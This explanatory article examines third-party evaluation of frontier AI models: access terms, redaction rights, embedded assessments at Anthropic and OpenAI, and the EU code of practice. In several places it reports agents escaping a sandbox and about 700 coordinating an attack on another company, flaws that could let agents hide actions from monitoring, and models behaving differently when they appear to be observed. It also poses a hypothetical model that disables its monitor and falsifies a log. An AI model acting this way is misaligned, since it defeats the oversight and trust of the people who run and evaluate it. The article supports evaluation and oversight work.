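# Legal mandates for third-party AI model evaluation and the leverage they give evaluators

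## What is third-party model evaluation, and what would give an evaluator leverage?

Third-party model evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people who do not work for the company that built it. The testers try to find out what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined person could make it do. Nearly all of this work happens at the invitation of the company, which sets the terms and can usually narrow or end the testers' access.

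Legislators have begun to change that. The EU has had a code of practice for general-purpose AI since 2025, Illinois passed an audit law in 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors the same year, and members of the US Congress have proposed federal schemes. Making evaluation mandatory does not by itself determine how much leverage evaluators get.

### Frontier models and the decision to release them

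The companies that train and release AI models are developers (EU law calls them "providers"). The most capable models are frontier models, though people draw the line in different places. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. A model can therefore stop being frontier without changing, because its rivals improve. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues prefer capability to computing power or money spent as the measure because it bears more directly on risk.

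Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. One threshold might be the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities first and then assess whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may support either stage.

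The frameworks give developers wide discretion over whether to involve outsiders. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic commits to external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, found that one developer promised to publish key materials and consult outside experts but did not require any third party to replicate the results.

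A release decision is the developer's choice of whether, when and with what restrictions to make a model available to customers. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), described a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before release. A developer that finds strong hacking skills may make the model refuse certain tasks for the general public. One that finds its model lying may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The developer makes all of these decisions, and an outside evaluator's result is one of several inputs.

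Some of the risk also arises before release. Developers increasingly use their most capable models in their own research, and in July 2026 OpenAI models that were being tested internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Partly for this reason, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for a power to stop not only releases but also training runs above a stated size and any decision to let autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

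### Who the evaluators are

The best-known outside evaluators are small nonprofits and research labs. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI because she thought a neutral organisation should develop these tests. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, METR had 20 employees in March 2024 and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developer's intentions. Transluce and Redwood Research do related work.

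Commercial firms have also started evaluating models. In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as the first outside company to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI's main business is supplying training data to AI companies. Anthropic has since teamed up with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

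Some third-party evaluators are government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. NAAIMES (2026) lists ten members of the network they belong to, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Being part of a government does not by itself give an institute the legal power to access models. The US institute gained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through agreements that the two companies signed voluntarily in August 2024.

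Brundage and colleagues report that the UK and US institutes, which had access by agreement, found safety problems in testing that developers then fixed before release. But the developers in these cases wanted to know about problems, so the cases are weak evidence of what happens when a developer doesn't.

Taking part in a test also does not mean controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several government institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and are listed as co-authors of the exercise's report. But Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of a Kenyan team running a model.

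### Testing a model and auditing a company

Model evaluators examine how a model behaves, while compliance auditors check whether a company followed a law or its own safety framework. Writers on AI policy often use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely.

*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an example of the former, an experiment by Transluce. The researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to catch. Transluce needed the models and a good experimental design to find this out, but did not need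 to read any company policy.

The Illinois law is an example of the other kind, because it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test each new model for help with biological weapons and send the results to a named executive before launch. The auditor would ask for the test records, check their dates, and confirm that the executive received the results, perhaps without ever prompting the model. A developer could pass such an audit with a model that is dangerous in a way the framework never listed, or fail it with a harmless model because its records were sloppy.

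Some work falls between the two. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. It was an evaluation because the tester measured how a safeguard performed, but it tested the company's defences more than the model.

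Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" more broadly than Illinois uses "audit". Their auditors would verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. An article that favours "auditing" and a statute that requires an "audit" may therefore refer to quite different work.

### Seven questions about leverage

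Leverage is an evaluator's ability to obtain access, publish findings and have them acted on when the developer would rather not. It matters most when the developer is unwilling, since almost any arrangement works while both sides agree. An evaluator can be independent without having leverage, because the developer may still refuse it access. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation by whether evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources.

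Seven questions bring out how much leverage an arrangement gives.

1. Who must admit the evaluator? If nobody must, the developer picks the moment as well as the guest. Charnock and colleagues point to a selection effect: companies may agree to one-off reviews more readily when they expect good news.

2. Who chooses it? A duty to admit some evaluator is worth less if the developer may pick the most accommodating one. The choice can reach down to individuals. At OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the company in many cases approves each member of the outside teams.

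3. Who pays it? Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, observe that many evaluators are small and so prone to depend on the companies they assess. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a fund that all participating developers pay into and an independent body runs. Money is only part of it, because an evaluator may also rely on free computing credits. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, and a provider's credits as only partly so, since the provider can withdraw them.

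4. What may it see? At the low end is black-box access, which means sending prompts and reading replies. Beyond that lie the model's internal workings, training records, monitoring systems and staff. Time belongs here as well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators typically get limited amounts of model access, technical information and time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents help an auditor no more than none do, and that what auditors need is access to people.

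5. May it publish? The hard part is who controls the redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that his company could remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material from an evaluator's report but could not cut a finding for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, expects redaction to be a political and commercial question all the same. A related matter is whether evaluators may describe what they were unable to check. Apollo Research secured that right at OpenAI, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Without it, readers cannot tell a clean result from a test that never looked in the right place.

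6. What follows from a bad finding? Possibly nothing. Charnock and colleagues set out a range that runs from no formal procedure, through a senior employee or the board, up to a government body. *Who Can Say No?* would add a time limit at each step and, at the top, a person with the power to stop the activity who does not report to the chief executive.

7. Who can go to a regulator or court? It might be the evaluator, or a regulator acting on its own initiative, or nobody. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest an arbitration body whose rulings on access would bind the company.

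Strength in one respect, such as access or freedom to publish, can give an evaluator little leverage if it is weak in another. An evaluator who may publish anything but sees only the public product will mostly learn what any careful customer could. One who works in the developer's office under a strict confidentiality agreement may learn a great deal but be unable to tell anyone.

### Permissions, rights and standing

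Most evaluators today have permission to test a model, and the developer does nothing wrong by withdrawing that permission. A right, however, places a matching duty on someone else. If an evaluator has a right to twenty days of access, the developer must provide twenty days, and cutting them short is a breach.

A contract can turn an evaluator's permission into a right. *Who Can Say No?* relies on this and argues that its scheme could start without any new law. But the developer also negotiates the contract, and a contract it can terminate at will gives the evaluator little more than permission. Brundage and colleagues describe current agreements as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees.

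Legislation may give evaluators a right of access, or it may only impose a duty on developers that they owe to a regulator. The EU code, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This puts an obligation on the company but gives no particular evaluator a right of access. An evaluator whom the company turns away could report this to the regulator, which could then decide whether to act.

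It isn't clear whether an evaluator is better off when a company's duty is owed to the evaluator or to a regulator. A regulator may have investigators and the power to fine, while a nonprofit with a few dozen staff may hesitate to sue a company whose cooperation it will need for the next model. But a regulator can be slow, short of experts, or under political pressure not to act, and then a duty owed only to the regulator doesn't help the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues try to get some of the advantages of both. Under their proposal, the evaluator requests information, the company may object and offer an alternative, and the arbitration body decides between them.

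In court, "standing" means having enough at stake in a dispute to bring a case. An evaluator's enforceable standing is broader than the right to sue. An evaluator has it when denying it access, or suppressing its finding, breaches a duty that the evaluator, an arbitrator, a regulator or a state attorney general can enforce. So an evaluator may have enforceable standing without being able to file a lawsuit. Conversely, an evaluator with a signed contract can go to court, but if the contract lets the developer end access for any reason, the evaluator has no right to continued access for the court to enforce.

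### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer agrees to give an outside evaluator twenty days with an unreleased model. On the tenth day, while the model is working as an agent on a long task, the evaluator sees it switch off the software that monitors it and write a false log entry. The evaluator tells the developer that afternoon. The next morning the evaluator's accounts no longer work, and a week later the developer releases the model.

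The developer says the behaviour came from an artificial test setup, which may be true. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to be sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Ten more days might have settled the point, and leverage would have kept the test going long enough to find out whether the evaluator was correct.

If the evaluator only had permission to test, the developer broke no duty by locking it out. If a contract promised the full twenty days, the evaluator can claim a breach, but customers will have been using the model for months before anyone rules on the claim, and a confidentiality clause may keep the finding private until then. If the developer had a duty to a regulator to complete an outside test, the regulator has grounds to act but must first learn of the lockout, and the evaluator may be the only one outside the company who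 knows. If the evaluator had a right of access, it can demand to be let back in without waiting for anyone else to act.

Even then, the model would still be on sale. The power to get back into the building does not include the power to delay a release. That requires a separate rule, such as a ban on releasing a model while an outside test is unfinished or a serious finding is unanswered.

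## What can evaluators do today, when developers decide the terms?

Most outside evaluators still test frontier models remotely, through a login that the developer supplies. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let a few of them inside, with access to internal code, records and staff. Both companies did this by agreement, so the terms of each agreement determine what an evaluator can find out and whom it can tell.

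### Testing from outside

In November 2025, OpenAI described three ways it works with outsiders. Independent evaluators test for dangerous abilities such as hacking, reviewers check the company's own test methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their field. OpenAI attaches confidentiality and publication terms to the work.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of an evaluation on the developer's terms. In June 2026, OpenAI let METR send prompts to the finished model and to a "railfree" version without the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR (2026) warned readers at the start of its write-up that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers of such a post can tell that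 OpenAI was willing to have everything in it published, but not what METR would have written without needing approval.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

According to Charnock and colleagues, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, when it spent three weeks working on Anthropic's agent monitoring. The one METR employee involved examined only some of the monitoring systems, and METR published its account on 26 March. METR takes no fee for such work. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations, though the developers it evaluates give it access and free tokens (the units used to measure model usage).

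Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, joined on contract by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the visit in detail. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It limited their study to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they had seven questions to answer. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had run its inquiry and planned to fix the problem.

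The two days became six because the investigators kept reporting what was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had built the set and got two more days in early August. After their second report to the company noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI had them back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. The investigators had no right to any of this, but they were preparing a report for publication that would list every gap as a limitation, and that seems to have been enough to persuade OpenAI.

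The investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they could not search the company's infrastructure data directly. They relied on OpenAI's word for several facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted, though they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

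OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their visit, but it could redact any other non-public information. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Even so, the public learned that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack, findings that were unflattering to OpenAI.

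METR and Redwood ran a separate exercise at OpenAI during the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

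So the same two organisations, working with the same company in the same month, could tell readers about redactions in one project but not in the other. Evaluators and developers negotiate these terms from scratch for each agreement.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October 2026

Anthropic's current arrangement with METR goes further than any of these. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

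Anthropic withholds architecture details because the evaluators may also work for other companies and the designs could leak. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR under binding agreements. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' material.

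METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation four months earlier, by contrast, OpenAI had to approve the whole post.

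METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the lower two. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

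Anthropic likens the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company. He says large banks get rotating teams and decades of examined process, whereas six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another difference, which Krell does not mention, is that bank examiners are sent by a regulator and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

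### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table draws on an account of the four announcements by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi.

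| Evaluator | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; a broader test of monitoring has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
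| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. In October it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would examine how test results inform release decisions, which none of the work agreed so far covers.

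Goodfire differs from the others. The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair given its main audience.

### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits its access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if supplying it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because it might make the company look bad. OpenAI also picks which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

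What Apollo may then tell the public depends on five further terms.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess. So if OpenAI withholds a dataset, readers should at least learn that a question went unanswered.

**Redaction.** OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo concludes that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its errors, and the proof is a page of reward data. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the page, which would leave the conclusion without its proof. The ban on removing unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive, and almost any finding about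 training will contain something confidential. Apollo's summary of the terms names nobody to settle disagreements.

Apollo can comment on redactions, explaining how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is probably its best protection against abuse of the redaction clause, because readers will be able to tell from the report when a heavy cut was made.

**Employee statements.** Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, provided the agreement covers that monitor and that month. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement.

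If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but Apollo still can't publish what the engineer told it.

The attestation rule is reasonable in that an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an informal remark does not. But interviews are most useful for learning what nobody wrote down, and the rule keeps that information from being published. OpenAI also chooses the interviewees, so staff access under this agreement mostly gives Apollo leads to follow up in the records.

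### Do the agreements meet Altman's pledge?

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic and give independent evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements fall well short of that promise. They are brief pilots, and the evaluators cannot read Slack, the company's internal chat. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

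Charnock and colleagues had proposed a stricter standard in September. Developers would have to give evaluators any additional information they requested or share a specific reason for refusing. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Anthropic's arrangement comes close to this standard on access, except for access to architecture, while OpenAI's agreements define in advance what each evaluator may see.

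Apollo seems to agree about the standard. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* reports that Apollo has argued that truly independent scrutiny needs employee-level access, and that it calls what it accepted an "ambitious first step". In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, recalls watching outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

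OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge. It cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. That promise is much easier to keep than the pledge, because a six-week review by an outside firm could satisfy it without any evaluator being based at the company. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

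### What Anthropic cut from METR's November report

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic had supplied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and had let METR interview its researchers. METR estimated that the models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, though the group stood by that estimate.

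METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its researchers guessed that Anthropic was using AI to improve AI. They also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. They concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Readers cannot see much of the basis for these estimates. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed figures, and the company did not want to reveal exactly what was driving the speedup. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that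 the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

The second reason is serious. If a technique doubles the speed of AI research, there is a good safety argument for not publishing it. But the cut also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders, including readers of the report, can't tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

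Despite the redactions, METR published both the doubling and the criticism of the August risk report, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The redactions removed evidence, so the public must take METR's word for the size of the problem. That is better than taking Anthropic's word, especially since METR found that the company's own report had understated the problem.

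McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded team, so the October redaction rules may not have applied to it. It's also unclear whether they would have changed anything. News reports list the redaction categories as customer data, privileged material and architecture, and an account of what speeds up research doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

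Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He says it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. The researchers' open letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

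OpenAI gives a quite different account in its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes, denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to disappear.

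The use of disappearing messages doesn't show what the messages contained, though it looks bad, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled. A company is entitled to dismiss someone for leaking its model designs, and if that is what happened, the case has little bearing on safety evaluation. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for doing what makes an outside investigation work.

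Remaining staff may be more careful whichever version is true, because they know that a colleague who dealt with METR was fired and says he doesn't know which conversation led to it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expects people to speak less freely whatever the facts turn out to be. Signatories of the EU code accept a rule against retaliation, but the three researchers have so far made their case in posts, interviews and an open letter.

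KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI did not break with METR, which was among the four evaluators that signed in November, though for a narrower job than it had wanted.

### Is deep access by invitation better than a thin legal right?

Mother Jones does not regard the November assessments as independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine also notes that the Hugging Face investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers.

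Evaluators and developers can reasonably reply that voluntary access sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. No law requires a developer to give outsiders company laptops, an office and wide access to its internal tools, as Anthropic has done for METR. Illinois will require only an annual audit of compliance. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts containing agents' raw reasoning, and the researchers believe the exercise set "an excellent precedent". Even Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI agreed to the November assessments without being forced to.

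The record also suggests that developers don't drop evaluators who embarrass them. METR found previously unknown flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March and had six people inside the company by October. It helped reveal the scale of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI signed with it again in November. But both companies were under heavy public scrutiny at the time, and turning METR away would have looked bad. It is unclear whether a less prominent developer would have done the same.

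In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR relies on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew while they worked that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it means that a developer can influence a report without asking for a single change, because evaluators want future invitations.

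A legal right of entry would remove some of that pressure. It might also make developers less cooperative, with lawyers in the room and staff answering only what the auditor asks. I don't think anyone has good evidence yet on which effect is larger for AI.

 The two have not been tried side by side at any AI company.

### The locked-out evaluator

On the tenth of twenty days, the evaluator described earlier saw a model switch off its monitoring software and write a false log entry. The evaluator lost access the next morning, and the developer plans to release the model in a week.

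Under the terms METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator could do very little. It could write up the ten days, but the developer's communications and legal team would have to approve the text. It could refuse to endorse a softened version, but then customers would see no report, and few would notice.

Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could publish the finding in its report. The attestation rule would not apply because the evaluator saw the behaviour itself, and it could list the ten lost days among the report's limitations. The developer might ask it to remove the log entry as confidential, but the evaluator could tell readers how the removal affected the evidence. Apollo has two reports to write over four months, though, so its account could easily appear long after the release. Under Transluce's terms, the evaluator could not publish the result at all while the model remained internal.

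METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. If Anthropic ended its access, METR could say so and publish before the release without asking permission, subject to the fixed redaction categories. But it would have to work from whatever it had kept, because the computers belong to Anthropic.

Neither CNA nor UA.News reports a minimum term in that agreement or a penalty for ending it early. METR could warn customers and embarrass the company, and might well regain access as a result. But it could not insist on the remaining ten days, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

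## What does the EU code of practice promise outside evaluators?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale harms those models could cause, which the Act calls systemic risks. Developers can show that they do this by following the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and released the final text on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign the code report on their models to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the Commission, while those that don't sign have to meet the Act's requirements another way.

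The provisions on outside evaluators are in the Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of developers with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations outside Europe too. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text online.

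### Testing before release

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to their own teams, unless one of two exemptions applies. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer may need an outside evaluator for one risk and not for another. Every signatory must consider four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people at scale.

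The outside tests are part of a full risk assessment that a signatory must finish before it puts the model on the market. It must update the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, though it may reuse any parts that are still valid. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a stronger one in less than a month.

The code does not require outside evaluators for the lighter checks during training. It also sets no earlier deadline for a model that the company uses only internally, so a developer could use a powerful model in its own research for months before an outsider had to test it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during this stage of internal use.

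To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information they will see. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and be free to reach their own conclusions. They can still be paid, but the definition doesn't specify how much payment creates a financial dependence. A nonprofit that takes a fee for one test is presumably still independent, and a firm that earns most of its income from the developer presumably isn't. The definition also leaves open whether free computing credits, such as those the Hugging Face investigators used, create a financial dependence.

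### What evaluators should receive

Appendix 3.4 lists what a developer must give any team that evaluates its models, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to outsiders.

First, the code promises evaluators "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the chain of thought and the model's internal workings: activations (the values inside the network as it runs), gradients (how the output would change if the parameters changed) and logits (the raw scores used to pick each word). It also includes the version with the fewest safety measures, because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may appear unable to answer them.

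Evaluators should also get relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results. They should get enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineering help to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. They also need enough time, and according to the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

The code's example of 20 days is far longer than some evaluators have had. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This would not by itself show a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and the code allows shorter tests of some risks. But a developer that allowed five days for a new and complicated evaluation would have to explain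 why that was enough.

Appendix 3.2 also gives evaluators an argument for more access. It requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. An evaluator with only the public version and a few days can't do that, so one who is refused deeper access can argue that the developer is preventing the kind of test the code requires.

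The code lets developers weigh the security risk that deeper access poses to the model, and run background checks on anyone who could obtain its unreleased parameters. But it prohibits them from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, because they could otherwise see the questions and train the model to pass them.

### When a successor is "similarly safe"

A developer may skip outside evaluation of a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, called the safe reference model. Appendix 2 sets out the conditions.

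The older model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report (the safety and security report that signatories file for each model), unless the older model was on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know the older model well, which the code presumes if the developer built it.

The new model must then score no higher on lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and the risk in question, though the developer may disregard negligible increases and small ones that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other change that would materially raise the risk.

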